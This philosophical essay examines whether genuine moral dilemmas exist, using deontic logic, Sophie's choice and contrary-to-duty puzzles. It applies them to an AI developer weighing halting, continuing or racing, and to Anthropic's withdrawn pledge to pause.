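In *Two types of moral dilemmas* (1989), Vallentyne noted that almost everyone had been arguing about *obligation dilemmas*, in which morality requires each of several actions that the agent can't combine. He thought *prohibition dilemmas*, in which no available action is permissible, were much harder to rule out. Suikkanen's *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas* illustrates the difference with David, who promised to call his wife at exactly 5 p.m. and forgetfully promised to call a friend at the same time. David can call his wife, call his friend, or call neither. He faces an obligation dilemma under a theory that requires both calls, and a prohibition dilemma under one that forbids all three options.

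The developer's dilemma would be of the prohibition type, because it arises from constraints, which forbid actions. The worry is that halting, continuing and racing are all forbidden. Nobody argues that the developer is required to both halt and race.

In *Moral Dilemmas and Comparative Conceptions of Morality*, Vallentyne (1992) explains why this distinction is more than a matter of wording, even though forbidding an act seems the same as requiring its omission. An act is *weakly obligatory* if every alternative to it is wrong, and *strongly obligatory* if it is also permissible. Normally, an act that is weakly obligatory is also strongly obligatory. But if every option is wrong, then every option is weakly obligatory and none is strongly obligatory.

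Weak obligations can conflict, but strong ones can't, because if one act is strongly obligatory, all its alternatives are wrong. Vallentyne imagines a club whose rules absolutely prohibit breaking a promise. The rules may be harsh, but they are coherent, even though a member who makes two incompatible promises will break them whatever she does.

### The proofs from deontic logic

Two proofs from deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission, are supposed to show that dilemmas are impossible. Let O*A* mean that the agent ought to do *A*, all things considered, and C*A* that the agent can do *A*. The symbol ¬ means "not", and □ means that something could not be otherwise.

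One proof uses a principle of *deontic consistency*, which holds that no act is both required and forbidden:

O*A* → ¬O¬*A*.

It also uses what might be called *inheritance*, which holds that if doing one thing inevitably involves another, a duty to do the first is also a duty to do the second:

□(*A* → *B*) → (O*A* → O*B*).

For Sartre's student, let *A* be staying with his mother and *B* joining the army.

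1. He ought to stay: O*A*.
2. He ought to join: O*B*.
3. He can't do both: ¬C(*A* and *B*).
4. If he joins, he inevitably doesn't stay: □(*B* → ¬*A*).
5. He ought to join, so by inheritance he ought not to stay: O¬*A*.
6. He ought to stay, so by consistency it is false that he ought not to stay: ¬O¬*A*.

Lines 5 and 6 contradict each other, so lines 1 to 3 can't all be true if the two principles are.

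The other proof relies on the principle that *ought implies can*, O*A* → C*A*, and on *agglomeration*, which turns two separate duties into a single duty to do both:

(O*A* and O*B*) → O(*A* and *B*).

This argument begins with the same three lines. By agglomeration, the student ought to both stay and join, O(*A* and *B*). But he can't do both, and ought implies can, so it is false that he ought to do both, ¬O(*A* and *B*), which again gives a contradiction.

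Opponents of dilemmas, such as Earl Conee and Michael Zimmerman, say that the principles are true because of what "ought" means, and so deny that anyone is ever in the situation described by lines 1 to 3. Defenders must give up at least one principle from each proof. E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg rejected "ought implies can", while Bernard Williams and Bas van Fraassen rejected agglomeration. In *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Beirlaen (2011) defends Williams's view of moral conflict but finds it too crude to drop agglomeration everywhere. For example, someone who ought to feed the cat and ought to lock the door surely ought to do both.

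Defenders of dilemmas commonly answer the consistency proof by rejecting inheritance, which has other problems too. You ought to help a man whom robbers have beaten, and you can't do that unless robbers have beaten him, but it doesn't follow that anybody ought to have beaten him. Few people want to give up consistency. It follows from two principles that Tanaka (2024) sets out in *The Logical Possibility of Moral Dilemmas in Expressivist Semantics*: whatever is obligatory is permissible, and an act is permissible just when there is no duty to omit it. Lemmon, who defended dilemmas, thought that a deontic logic without consistency would contain only truisms and paradoxes.

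Either side can insist on its starting point. Pointing out that dilemmas contradict agglomeration won't persuade a defender who regards dilemmas as the reason to doubt agglomeration. Ruth Barcan Marcus, another defender, argued that conflicting rules are still consistent if people could obey them all in some possible world. "Don't cut off people who rely on you" and "don't run a service that wrongs people" are consistent in this sense, because a better system could satisfy both. That is little help to a company whose system isn't good enough, although Marcus thought that a moral code should also include a duty to avoid such conflicts in advance.

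The proofs begin with two requirements, but the developer faces three prohibitions, which a critic could try to restate as requirements. If halting (*H*) is wrong, the developer ought not to halt, O¬*H*, and likewise O¬*C* for continuing and O¬*R* for racing. By agglomeration, it ought to do none of the three, which is impossible if they are its only options, so a contradiction follows again.

Vallentyne's two senses of obligation block this move. In the strong sense, O¬*H* implies that not halting is permissible, which someone who believes in the dilemma denies. In the weak sense, it means only that halting is wrong. Nothing then guarantees that the developer can satisfy all its weak obligations together, or that what it is weakly obliged to do is permissible. Standard deontic logic supplies this guarantee with the principle that, for any act, either doing it or not doing it is permissible.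 But the club's rules conflict with that principle and still make sense, so Vallentyne concludes that it isn't a truth of logic. If morality always leaves a permissible option, that must be because of what morality in particular demands.

### Must something be good enough?

Conee accepts that a club's rules can leave its members with no permissible option, but thinks morality is different. In 1982 he called the idea of two conflicting absolute obligations "absolutely, unconditionally, and not merely prima facie incredible". In 1989 he tried to explain why, arguing that an act is obligatory only if the agent does it in all the morally best lives still open to them. No life can include two incompatible acts, so they can't both be obligatory.

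Vallentyne objects that Conee's argument assumes morality demands the best. Conee can weaken the assumption and say that an act is obligatory if the agent does it in every life open to them that is good enough. To rule out prohibition dilemmas as well, where every option is wrong, he then needs to add that everyone always has a good enough life open to them.

Whether to accept that premise depends on what "good enough" means. Conee judges each option against the alternatives, like a teacher who grades on a curve and passes the top half of the class, so at least one option always passes. Someone who thinks that breaking a promise can never be good enough applies a fixed standard, which every option may fail. Conee suggests that applying such a standard confuses what is obligatory with what is ideal. Vallentyne replies that a person can keep the two apart, for example by holding that an ideal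 life would include giving a large share of one's income to the poor but that nobody is obliged to do so.

Foot's rule is that the trolley driver should do the least injury he can. Some option always does the least, so a developer that accepts this rule can't face a dilemma in which every option is wrong, however badly they all turn out. Under an absolute ban on killing, every option is wrong if each one involves killing someone.

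Another argument for dilemmas is that some values can't be compared. Perhaps ten lives are neither better, worse nor equal in value to 1,000 people's privacy and good name, so neither halting nor continuing is the better option. Suikkanen discusses a proposal that options which can't be ranked against each other are all impermissible. James Dreier objects that if neither option is better, it is hard to see why both should be impermissible rather than both permissible. Suikkanen adds that the proposal creates dilemmas where there are none. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend at a café, and an evil demon will inflict 20 years of excruciating pain on her if you turn up. If keeping promises and preventing harm were never comparable, this would be a dilemma, but obviously you should stay at home.

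### Is doing nothing always an option?

Alex Rajczi thinks the argument about logic has distracted both sides. Rajczi (2002), in *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas*, holds that ordinary ethics would settle the matter, because dilemmas are possible if and only if there can be an absolute prohibition on *allowing* something to happen.

The argument starts from a simple picture of morality, in which people weigh the reasons for each option and do whatever the strongest reasons support. If the reasons for two options are equally strong, they may choose either. Given that ought implies can, this picture rules out dilemmas. It also excludes absolute constraints, because an absolute constraint against murder would rule murder out before the weighing begins. Adding such constraints seems to make dilemmas possible, since an agent might have only two options, both ruled out.

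But the acts people usually think of as absolutely forbidden, such as murder and torture, are things people do freely, rather than things they allow. Someone who must not kill Ann and must not kill Bob can therefore obey both constraints by doing nothing, which at worst allows deaths. If they can't do nothing, because an outside force is moving their limbs, they aren't acting freely and so break neither constraint.

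A dilemma therefore arises only if allowing some harms is also absolutely forbidden. Suppose a police officer can stop a bomb only by torturing the man who planted it. If only torture is absolutely forbidden, the officer must not torture him. The officer faces a dilemma only if letting the bomb's victims die is absolutely forbidden too.

Critics object that such a ban would have to depend on the number of victims, and absolute constraints don't depend on numbers. It would be odd if letting a million people die were absolutely forbidden but letting 900,000 die were not. Rajczi answers that the ban could cover letting anyone die at all, just as the ban on murder covers every murder. Rajczi claims only that nobody has yet given a good reason to rule out such a ban, not that one exists.

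There is some reason to doubt that every available option can be wrong. A ban on ever letting anyone die would put nearly everyone in the wrong all the time, because most people could prevent a few deaths by giving away more of what they own. A narrower ban, such as one on letting your own children starve, would be more believable. Yet most people think that a father may not murder a stranger for food even if his children will otherwise starve, so even this duty seems to give way when it conflicts with a constraint against killing.

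Rajczi's argument also assumes that someone who does nothing does no harm, and a developer with running systems can't take this for granted. Suppose everyone at the company stops work on Friday. Over the weekend the system goes on answering questions and inventing criminal records. A few weeks later the service shuts down because nobody has paid the electricity bill. So doing nothing means continuing at first and halting later.

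Quinn's train passenger and Thomson's trolley driver both kill someone by sitting still. If the developer's relation to its hosted systems is like a driver's to a vehicle, the developer does harm over that weekend even though nobody acts. A dilemma could therefore arise even if allowing harm were never forbidden. It would require an agent who controls a machine that does harm until somebody stops it, and who would also do harm by stopping it.

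The trolley driver can spare the five or spare the one, but he can't spare all six. An opponent might reply that he therefore isn't free to avoid killing, so the constraint doesn't apply to him. Whether that excuses him depends on whether his duty to spare the five and his duty to spare the one combine into a single duty to spare all six, which he can't fulfill. Philosophers have long disputed whether duties combine in this way, a principle they call agglomeration.

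For most users of a hosted model, however, switching it off only allows harm, so halting is the developer's nearest equivalent to doing nothing, even though it takes some action. If every affected user is in this position, Rajczi's argument applies with "halt" in place of "do nothing", and there is no dilemma unless allowing some harms is absolutely forbidden.

### Guilt and regret

Williams, Marcus and, more recently, Lisa Tessman have used the way people feel after a choice to argue that moral dilemmas exist. Sartre's student will rightly feel guilty about his mother if he joins the army, and about the war if he stays. On their view, guilt is appropriate only for someone who has done wrong, so he must do wrong whichever he chooses.

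McConnell and Conee reply that the student should feel something, but it needn't be guilt. Regret can be just as intense, and doesn't imply that the person did anything wrong. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anesthetic will bitterly regret the pain, but has no reason to think the amputation was wrong. Insisting that the student feels guilt rather than regret assumes that he did wrong, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. Fives (2024) argues that Williams hasn't fully explained even regret, because he still needs to show why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that was outweighed by a better one.

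It is also doubtful that guilt is appropriate only after wrongdoing. In one of McConnell's cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia retells, a seven-year-old boy on a sled skids under a car and dies. The driver, Bill, was driving at a safe speed and couldn't have seen him. Bill did nothing wrong, yet he feels something very like guilt, and people would think less of him if he calmly announced that it wasn't his fault and he owed the parents nothing. Sayre-McCord uses Adam Smith's word for such people, "piacular", which means that they have something to atone for without being guilty.

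The argument works better in some cases than in others. Marcus thought that a doctor with two patients in equal need, who can save only one, is guilty whichever she saves. Patricia Greenspan finds this implausible, and it does seem harsh. Tessman avoids the doctor's case by limiting the claim to *non-negotiable* requirements. Violating one of these causes a loss that no one should have to bear and that no benefit can make up for. If two of them conflict, the agent fails morally whatever they do. A preventable death might be such a loss, but an invented criminal record that the developer corrects within a day probably isn't.

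A company doesn't feel guilt, so for a developer the argument has to be about whether the families of the dead users could rightly blame it for halting, and whether the 1,000 could just as rightly blame it for continuing. Either group might well be angry, but their anger doesn't settle whether the company deserves blame, just as Bill's feelings don't settle whether he did wrong.

### Sophie's choice

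The hardest case for those who deny that moral dilemmas exist comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live and which will be killed. If she refuses, both will be killed. In Sartre's case one duty might outweigh the other, but here the same duty applies equally to each child, and it makes no sense to say that a duty outweighs itself.

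Opponents usually reply that Sophie is required only to save one child or the other, which replaces the two duties O*A* and O*B* with the single duty O(*A* or *B*). Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, accepts that some conflicts have no solution, but argues that even then the agent's only all-things-considered duty is this *disjunctive* one. The reply is natural in the case of a swimmer who can reach only one of two drowning people, because hardly anyone thinks the swimmer does wrong by saving either.

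The disjunctive reply is less natural for Sophie, who has to name the child who will die rather than merely fail to reach one of them. A mother might think she must never do that, so some philosophers regard Sophie's case as a prohibition dilemma and think the reply fits such cases less well. But she can refuse to choose, in which case the guard kills both children and she has only failed to prevent it. On Rajczi's account, her position is a true dilemma only if failing to save a child she could have saved is itself absolutely forbidden.

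Sayre-McCord argues that Sophie can have, besides her disjunctive duty, a separate duty to decide in a way that reflects what is at stake. This is a reply to the worry that a disjunctive duty would let her toss a coin, which would be grotesque. A disjunctive duty also does not permit every option that would otherwise be forbidden. If halting and continuing were equally bad, the developer might be free to choose between them, but racing would still be forbidden because it does far more harm than either.

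### Would it be unfair to demand the impossible?

Sayre-McCord's own argument begins with the feeling that it is a mistake to call Sophie a wrongdoer, because she is a victim. A god who gave people commandments that couldn't all be kept, and then condemned them for failing, would be treating them unfairly. A morality that did the same would be open to the same complaint.

Sayre-McCord turns this feeling into an argument. He takes any theory that allows dilemmas and builds what he calls its *fairer counterpart*. This is the same theory, except that where the original would require two things that can't both be done, the counterpart requires only one or the other. It keeps all the original's values and nearly all the evidence for them, but it never requires the impossible. On any plausible theory, requiring the impossible is unfair. The counterpart is therefore better by the original theory's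 own standards, and this is a reason to believe it instead.

Sayre-McCord thinks that if you discover that a supposed moral principle is unfair, you have a reason to doubt that it was ever true. One might object that people can't discover what is true by asking what would be nicer. A lawyer who finds that a fairer tax code is possible, for example, hasn't learned anything about the present one. But Sayre-McCord thinks that morality differs from law in this respect.

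He concedes that the argument won't persuade someone whose most basic principles directly imply that there are dilemmas. He is also unsure whether a set of principles can be unfair, or only the people who apply them. If only people can be unfair, he would argue that those who believe in dilemmas blame others unfairly.

The argument is much more persuasive about Sophie than about a technology company. The developer built the systems that wrong people and earns money from them, and whether it can complain about a dilemma it created is a separate question. Fairness to the people it harms matters too. Under the counterpart, they can still receive an apology or compensation, but the company did not wrong them. A man who lost his job because a system invented a criminal conviction for him may not find that fairer.

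Cholbi (2016) takes a middle position, arguing that people should deliberate as though there were no moral dilemmas, whether or not there are any. This is good advice for a developer, because a company convinced that all its options are wrong has little reason to look for a better one and a strong incentive to choose the most profitable.

### When the developer's dilemma would be genuine

For the developer to be in a real dilemma, all of the following would have to be true:

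- Halting violates someone's rights. Either it does harm to some users, such as those with a claim to continued service, or letting users die is absolutely forbidden.
- Continuing violates someone's rights too. The developer itself does the harm, and it can't stop the violations without withdrawing the service.
- Racing is also wrong, even though it lowers the total risk of catastrophe.
- The developer has no permissible fourth option.
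- Morality sets a fixed pass mark, so that the least bad option can still be wrong.

The last condition affects how much the others matter. Suppose again that two users have paid for a promised service, that moving them to another one would take a month, and that the 1,000 violations are spread evenly over a year. If the developer halts today, it kills two people. If it closes down over a month, about 83 more people suffer violations. Someone who holds that killing and these lesser wrongs are both absolutely forbidden will say that both options are wrong. On Foot's rule, the developer should take the month. On the earlier figures, the year's violations do as much injury as 15.4 deaths, so a month's violations do as much as about 1.3, which is less than the two deaths caused by halting today.

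It may not have to wrong the 83 either. A company that hosts its own model can close it to the public on the first day and keep it running for its two contract customers until they have moved. That would protect the people with the clearest claim and prevent almost all of the violations. Even a strict absolutist could accept it if the restricted service wronged nobody.

Users whom the withdrawal itself would injure are harder to protect, because the developer may not know who they are. A contented person who would despair at losing an AI companion looks much like any other customer. If some of these people would die, and the developer could not identify them or prepare them for the loss, then halting would kill people the developer couldn't exempt. If the constraint against killing has no exceptions, and the constraint against the wrongs the system does to others is equally strict, the developer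 would have no permissible option.

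## What changes if the developer created the conflict, and what does it owe?

Someone who promises to spend the same Saturday with two friends in different cities must break one promise, but they needn't have made the second. Their conflict is *self-imposed*, unlike Sophie's, which a guard forced on her. The medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas thought that conflicts of duty arise only for people who have already done wrong, and the American philosopher Alan Donagan defended a similar view in the 1970s and 1980s.

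Donagan held that conflicts people create for themselves don't count against a moral theory, just as a recipe isn't faulty because a cook who left out the eggs can't follow the rest of it. Aquinas observed that many of these conflicts can be escaped. A man set on winning admiration does wrong if he does his duty for that reason, and also if he neglects it, but he can give up the wish for admiration. Similarly, a developer might find that every option that preserves its market share wrongs somebody, but it can escape that conflict if it is willing to lose market share.

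Thomas Hill, another American philosopher, objects that a theory has to guide people who have already gone wrong, since nearly everyone has. The person who made two promises, for example, still needs to know which friend to visit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Hill as saying that morality calls on each person "to decide conscientiously and to act rightly from that point on".

Hill is right about the need for guidance, but a person can have guidance and still be at fault. The double-booked friend should probably keep the more important promise, but owes the other friend more than they would if a flood had kept them at home. They also can't complain, as Sophie could, that morality unfairly demands the impossible, because they created the conflict. How a developer got into a conflict therefore affects what it owes, even if it doesn't change which option is best now.

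### How much of the conflict did the developer make?

Making people dependent isn't always wrong. Surgeons do it when they fit pacemakers. It becomes wrong when a provider encourages people to give up their alternatives and makes no plan for the end of the service. Suppose again that four of the ten dependent users stopped attending a clinic that has since closed. If the developer advertised its system as a replacement for the clinic, it helped create the danger these four now face, and they have a stronger complaint than if they had switched against its advice.

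The developer is more clearly responsible for the 1,000 violations if it released the system too early. A company that knew its system invented criminal records could have tested it for longer or offered it to fewer people, so it can't treat the harm to the victims as bad luck. A company that tested carefully and missed a fault nobody had foreseen is less to blame, at least until it learns of the fault and leaves the system on.

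The developer's share of the danger from rivals is much harder to measure. A company that enters the race gives the others a reason to hurry. Suppose that the rivals would have posed a risk of 7 in 1,000 if the developer had never existed, and that its entry raised this to 10. If racing now would lower the total risk from 10 to 9, the developer could truthfully say so, but it would be removing only a third of the risk it had added.

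A developer that created the conflict can't undo that, but it should still reduce the danger, just as an arsonist should still put out as much of the fire as he can. It has a stronger reason to do this than a bystander has, but it may not wrong other people to do it. If racing wrongs people, it doesn't become permissible because the developer is reducing a danger it created.

A developer can also create its own commercial pressure. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training" if one proved necessary. A company that borrows heavily against the profits of a model it hasn't built yet may not be able to afford a pause. The company chose to take on that debt, and other people shouldn't have to bear a greater risk because of it.

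### "If you build it, build it safely"

Some duties apply only to people who are breaking another duty or have already broken it. Logicians call them *contrary-to-duty obligations*. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that they are surprisingly hard to express in deontic logic. Chisholm's own example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* sets out, concerns a man who ought to go and help his neighbors. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* uses a version with a promise:

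1. You ought to keep your promise to help a friend on Friday.
2. It ought to be that if you keep the promise, you don't apologize on Saturday.
3. If you don't keep the promise, you ought to apologize on Saturday.
4. You don't keep the promise.

All four statements can obviously be true together. Now let *k* mean that you keep the promise and *a* that you apologize. In standard deontic logic, the natural way to write the four lines is

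O*k*, O(*k* → ¬*a*), ¬*k* → O*a*, ¬*k*.

The first two premises imply that you ought not to apologize, O¬*a*, and the last two imply that you ought to, O*a*. Standard deontic logic doesn't allow both, so describing an ordinary broken promise in it leads to a contradiction.

James Forrester's 1984 puzzle of the *gentle murder* is closer to the developer's situation. Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if he does, he ought to do it gently. Suppose Smith is going to murder Jones. It seems to follow that he ought to murder Jones gently. Murdering gently requires murdering, so by the principle of inheritance Smith ought to murder Jones. This conclusion is absurd and contradicts the first premise.

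The same steps lead from "if you build it, build it safely" to "you ought to build it". Few people would argue this way openly, but a company can slip into similar reasoning when it treats its care in building a dangerous system as a reason to build one.

One way to block the argument is to reject inheritance, the rule that if you ought to do something, you ought to do whatever it entails. Another is to treat the duty as a comparison among only the options that remain once a certain fact is settled. If someone is going to commit murder, a gentle murder is better than a brutal one, but it doesn't follow that they ought to commit murder. Logicians have proposed many other solutions, and Thomason suggests that none has won general agreement because the puzzle is several problems combined.

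A solution by Carmo and Jones is useful here because it distinguishes facts that are settled given what you have decided to do from facts that would be settled whatever you decided. If you have decided to break Friday's promise but could still keep it, Carmo and Jones say that you *actually* ought to apologize, while *ideally* you ought to keep the promise and have nothing to apologize for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the theory doesn't make clear which obligation you should act on.

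A developer that can still cancel its next system should do what would be ideal. The system is coming only because the developer decided to build it, so the developer can't use that decision as a reason to move on to how to build it. In a milder example from logic, there ought to be no fence around a house, but if there is one, it ought to be white. An owner who paints the fence white has followed the second rule but still ought to take the fence down. Likewise, a developer that has trained a dangerous model can't undo the training, but it can keep the model offline or delete it.

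Unlike a gentle murder, which is still a murder, an AI system that endangered nobody would give nobody a reason to object, so a developer that could build one would have no conflict to resolve. In practice, however, building "safely" usually means building more safely than otherwise. Suppose extra care halves the racing developer's own risk, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, and changes nothing else. That care would save 4 million expected lives, and if the developer races, it certainly ought to take it. But the developer would still cause 4 million expected deaths to prevent 16 million. Someone who thinks a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five would not accept killing one for every four saved.

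### Planning on your own weakness

A developer may sincerely intend to hold a new model back until it is safe, but also suspect that it will release the model anyway once a rival releases something better. *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) introduced a character with this problem. Professor Procrastinate has been invited to review a book. The best thing he can do is accept and write the review, and he is able to do so. But if he accepts, he will keep putting the review off and never write it, which would be worse than declining and letting someone else do it.

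*Possibilists* say he ought to accept, because the best course open to him begins with accepting. *Actualists*, including Jackson and Pargetter, say he ought to decline, because of what he would actually do if he accepted. They also say he ought to accept and write. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes a passage explaining that the first judgment comes from comparing accepting with declining, and the second from comparing the whole course of accepting and writing with its alternatives.

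Procrastinate can't both decline and accept, so this looks like another dilemma. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) gives Jackson and Pargetter's reply, which is that he ought to decline only because he wouldn't write the review. If he accepted and wrote it, it would no longer be true that he ought to decline, and he would have done everything he ought to do.

To apply this to a developer, suppose that the total risk of catastrophe is 10 in 1,000 if it doesn't train its next model, 6 in 1,000 if it trains the model and holds it back for safety work, and 12 in 1,000 if it trains the model and releases it early. A possibilist tells it to train the model and hold it back. An actualist who knows that it would release the model early tells it not to train. If nobody knows, but the developer will give in with probability *g*, the total risk from training, in thousandths, is

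6(1 − *g*) + 12*g* = 6 + 6*g*,

which is below 10 only if *g* is less than two-thirds. A recent alternative to both views, *Probabilism*, treats the future as open, and so suits a developer that can only estimate how it will behave. The calculation shows which course is less dangerous overall. A deontologist would also ask whether training the model wrongs the people it endangers.

Actualism can excuse people too easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes someone who would get drunk at an ex-partner's wedding and ruin it. Perhaps this person should stay away, but it would be strange if they could also get out of visiting their sick mother by predicting that they would get drunk there. A developer might likewise say that if it paused, it would give in after a month, so it would lose part of its lead and achieve nothing. Jackson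 and Pargetter can still criticize this developer, because it could pause and keep to the pause, and it ought to do so.

Outsiders such as a regulator or a prospective employee should plan on what the company is likely to do, because they can't make its decisions. The company can, so it should neither treat its own future weakness as beyond its control nor ignore it. Procrastinate could give the editor a large deposit that the editor keeps if the review is late. A developer could give a regulator the power to block a release, or announce its limits so publicly that going back on them would be humiliating.

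### Was the pledge to pause a promise?

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic publicly committed to pause training or delay releases whenever its models outpaced its safety measures. This was mostly a pledge to switch from racing to continuing, since business partners would keep the models they already had. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) went a little further, under which the company would replace a released model with a less capable one if nothing else reduced the danger enough.

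When Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, people disagreed about whether it had broken a promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he expected some people to be upset about the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast", a reference to Odysseus, whose sailors tied him up so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but acknowledged that it had been easy to think otherwise.

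Unlike Odysseus, who couldn't untie himself, Anthropic could release itself, because its own board could change the policy. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, argued that someone bound only to himself isn't bound at all, because he can release himself whenever he likes. But Anthropic hadn't claimed an unlimited right to do so. In the 2023 policy, it said it expected most updates to be incremental, and it gave an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, as an example of a reason to loosen the policy substantially. Similarly, a tenant whose lease lets the landlord update the building's rules would still object to an update that abolished the lease.

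Later versions widened the exception. By 2025 Anthropic said in a footnote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, conclude that all the commitments were therefore conditional in principle. They also think Anthropic gave the impression that the pause commitment was binding and failed to correct that impression.

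That impression matters on T. M. Scanlon's account of promising in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Roughly, if you deliberately lead someone to expect that you will do something, knowing that they want to be sure of it, you have to do it unless they release you or you have a special justification. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that its framework was meant to establish "clear expectations and accountability", which is close to what Scanlon had in mind. An employee who joined that autumn because of the pledge would have a strong claim, and one who joined in 2025 after reading the footnote would have a weaker one. Anthropic had promised nothing to people who had never heard of the policy, though they also lost a protection in February 2026.

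It is unclear how many people relied on the pledge. Critics said that some had made career decisions because of it, while Karnofsky said he had seen few specific examples. People may also have relied on it in less visible ways, for instance by campaigning for voluntary policies instead of laws. Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it considered the danger great enough to require a pause, which gave these people some time to adjust. A friend who tells you in January that he can't drive you to the hospital in March treats you better than one who doesn't turn up. But he still owes you an explanation, and he may owe you more than that if you sold your car because of his offer.

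Karnofsky argues that a company shouldn't commit itself to a major sacrifice unless it can be confident that the sacrifice will be right when the time comes. He thought that pausing alone in the political climate of early 2026 would make Anthropic look deluded and encourage its competitors, though he accepted that a lone pause might be right in other circumstances. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the commitment and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly. The second would have given the company an incentive to argue that its models added little risk, even if they added a lot. They prefer the third because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that the company won't follow.

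That is a good reason to withdraw a pledge openly instead of breaking it quietly. But it doesn't show that the people who relied on the pledge have no complaint, or that the pledge was void, as a promise to commit murder would be. A company that pauses only allows whatever harm its rivals then do, so a pledge to pause is not a promise to wrong anyone.

Withdrawing the pledge also can't remove a duty that never depended on it. A driver who takes back a promise to his wife not to drive drunk still must not drive drunk. If training a dangerous model wrongs the people it endangers, it does so whatever the company has published. Anthropic made a similar point in its 2023 policy, writing that the fact that other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

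### The cabin in the storm

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the standard example of owing compensation without having done wrong in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1978). An unexpected blizzard catches a hiker in the mountains. He breaks into a locked cabin, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Like the driver who takes a neighbor's car to get a bleeding child to the hospital, he infringes the owner's rights without violating them, and he owes the owner for the damage.

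Suppose the hiker had ignored the blizzard forecast. He may still break into the cabin, because he would otherwise freeze, but he owes the owner an apology as well as the money. If he had set out relying on the cabin and its firewood, the owner could reasonably be furious. A developer that ignored warnings about dependence or racing resembles the hiker who ignored the forecast, even if its least harmful option is now justified.

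An apology doesn't always imply guilt. The philosopher Simon Blackburn describes a coach who rightly picks Agnes for a team instead of Belinda, and who should still talk to Belinda and help her improve. A developer that shuts down a service for good reasons should do at least as much for its users. If it encouraged them to depend on the service, it should do much more. Someone passing a burning house needn't spend his savings to put out the fire, but the person whose cigarette started it can't so easily refuse because of the expense. The developer might have to pay for the four former clinic patients to see a doctor, or run the service at a loss until its contract customers have moved. It owes corrections, legal help and compensation for lost wages to the people its system falsely accused.

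A developer's duty to compensate the people it harms doesn't permit it to harm them whenever it is willing to pay. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that part of the reason is that people would live in fear of assault even if they knew they would be compensated for their injuries. The hiker's debt doesn't entitle him to use the cabin for holidays. A developer that budgets for lawsuits and leaves a known fault unrepaired is treating the violation of its victims' rights as a business expense.

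### Dirty hands

Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher, thought that some justified acts leave a person guilty as well as indebted. In *Political Action* (1973), he imagines a politician who believes that torture is wrong but orders the torture of a captured rebel to find out where bombs are hidden in a city. Walzer thinks that this may be the right thing to do and that the politician is still guilty of a moral crime. Walzer calls this having dirty hands, and thinks we can tell that the politician is a good man because he knows he has done wrong and doesn't pretend otherwise.

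Many philosophers find it contradictory to say that an act is both right, all things considered, and wrong. They can say instead that the politician infringed the rebel's rights with justification, if they think that anything could justify torture. But Walzer also asked who punishes such a politician. He admired the assassins in an Albert Camus play who kill a tyrannical official and accept execution for it. Politicians rarely face anyone with the authority to punish them, and they can easily excuse themselves after feeling guilty for a short time. Executives who say that competition left them no option free of wrongdoing face the same temptation. If they mean it, they should accept penalties and inspections set by others.

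The AI developer Anthropic has publicly admitted that it works in conditions it would not have chosen. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which describes the values and character it wants its models to have, Anthropic wrote that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably be developing AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. It still accepted full responsibility for its actions, and apologized to any of its models that its mistakes might already have harmed or wronged.

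This is more candid than most corporate statements, and it somewhat resembles the stance of Walzer's politician. But Anthropic is one of the competitors that create the pressure it describes, so it helped create these conditions. It also wrote the document for Claude, so the apology is addressed to its models and not to the members of the public whom its systems might endanger. A company gives up little by making such an admission unless the admission changes what the company does or pays.

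### Harm that nobody can repair

If a catastrophe killed everyone, the developer could never compensate its victims, but that doesn't by itself forbid it from taking the risk. A hiker with no money may still break in to save his life, so whether the break-in is acceptable doesn't depend on whether he can pay. Similarly, Foot's trolley driver may steer towards one workman to spare five, although he can never repay the one who dies.

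When compensation is impossible, the loss stays at its full size. Once the hiker has paid, the cabin's owner is roughly as well off as before, but nothing anyone does after a death makes it less bad for the person who died. The running case already includes each death at full weight, so adding a penalty because nobody could compensate the dead would count the same loss twice.

The impossibility of compensation matters more for its effect on a company's incentives. A firm that expects to pay for the accidents it causes has a financial reason to prevent them, but that reason disappears when the accident would destroy the firm, the courts and everyone who might sue. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has therefore proposed that when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe, courts should make the developer pay extra damages for the catastrophe it risked.

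If a life is worth, say, $10 million, then a 1 in 1,000 risk of death is worth $10,000. If a developer's system imposed that risk on all 8 billion people and it had to pay each of them in advance, it would owe $80 trillion. No company could afford that. The developer would answer that it owes nothing, because racing reduces the risk from rivals by twice as much as its own system adds, which leaves the public better off overall. People who believed this might well agree to waive the payment, but the developer would have to ask them.
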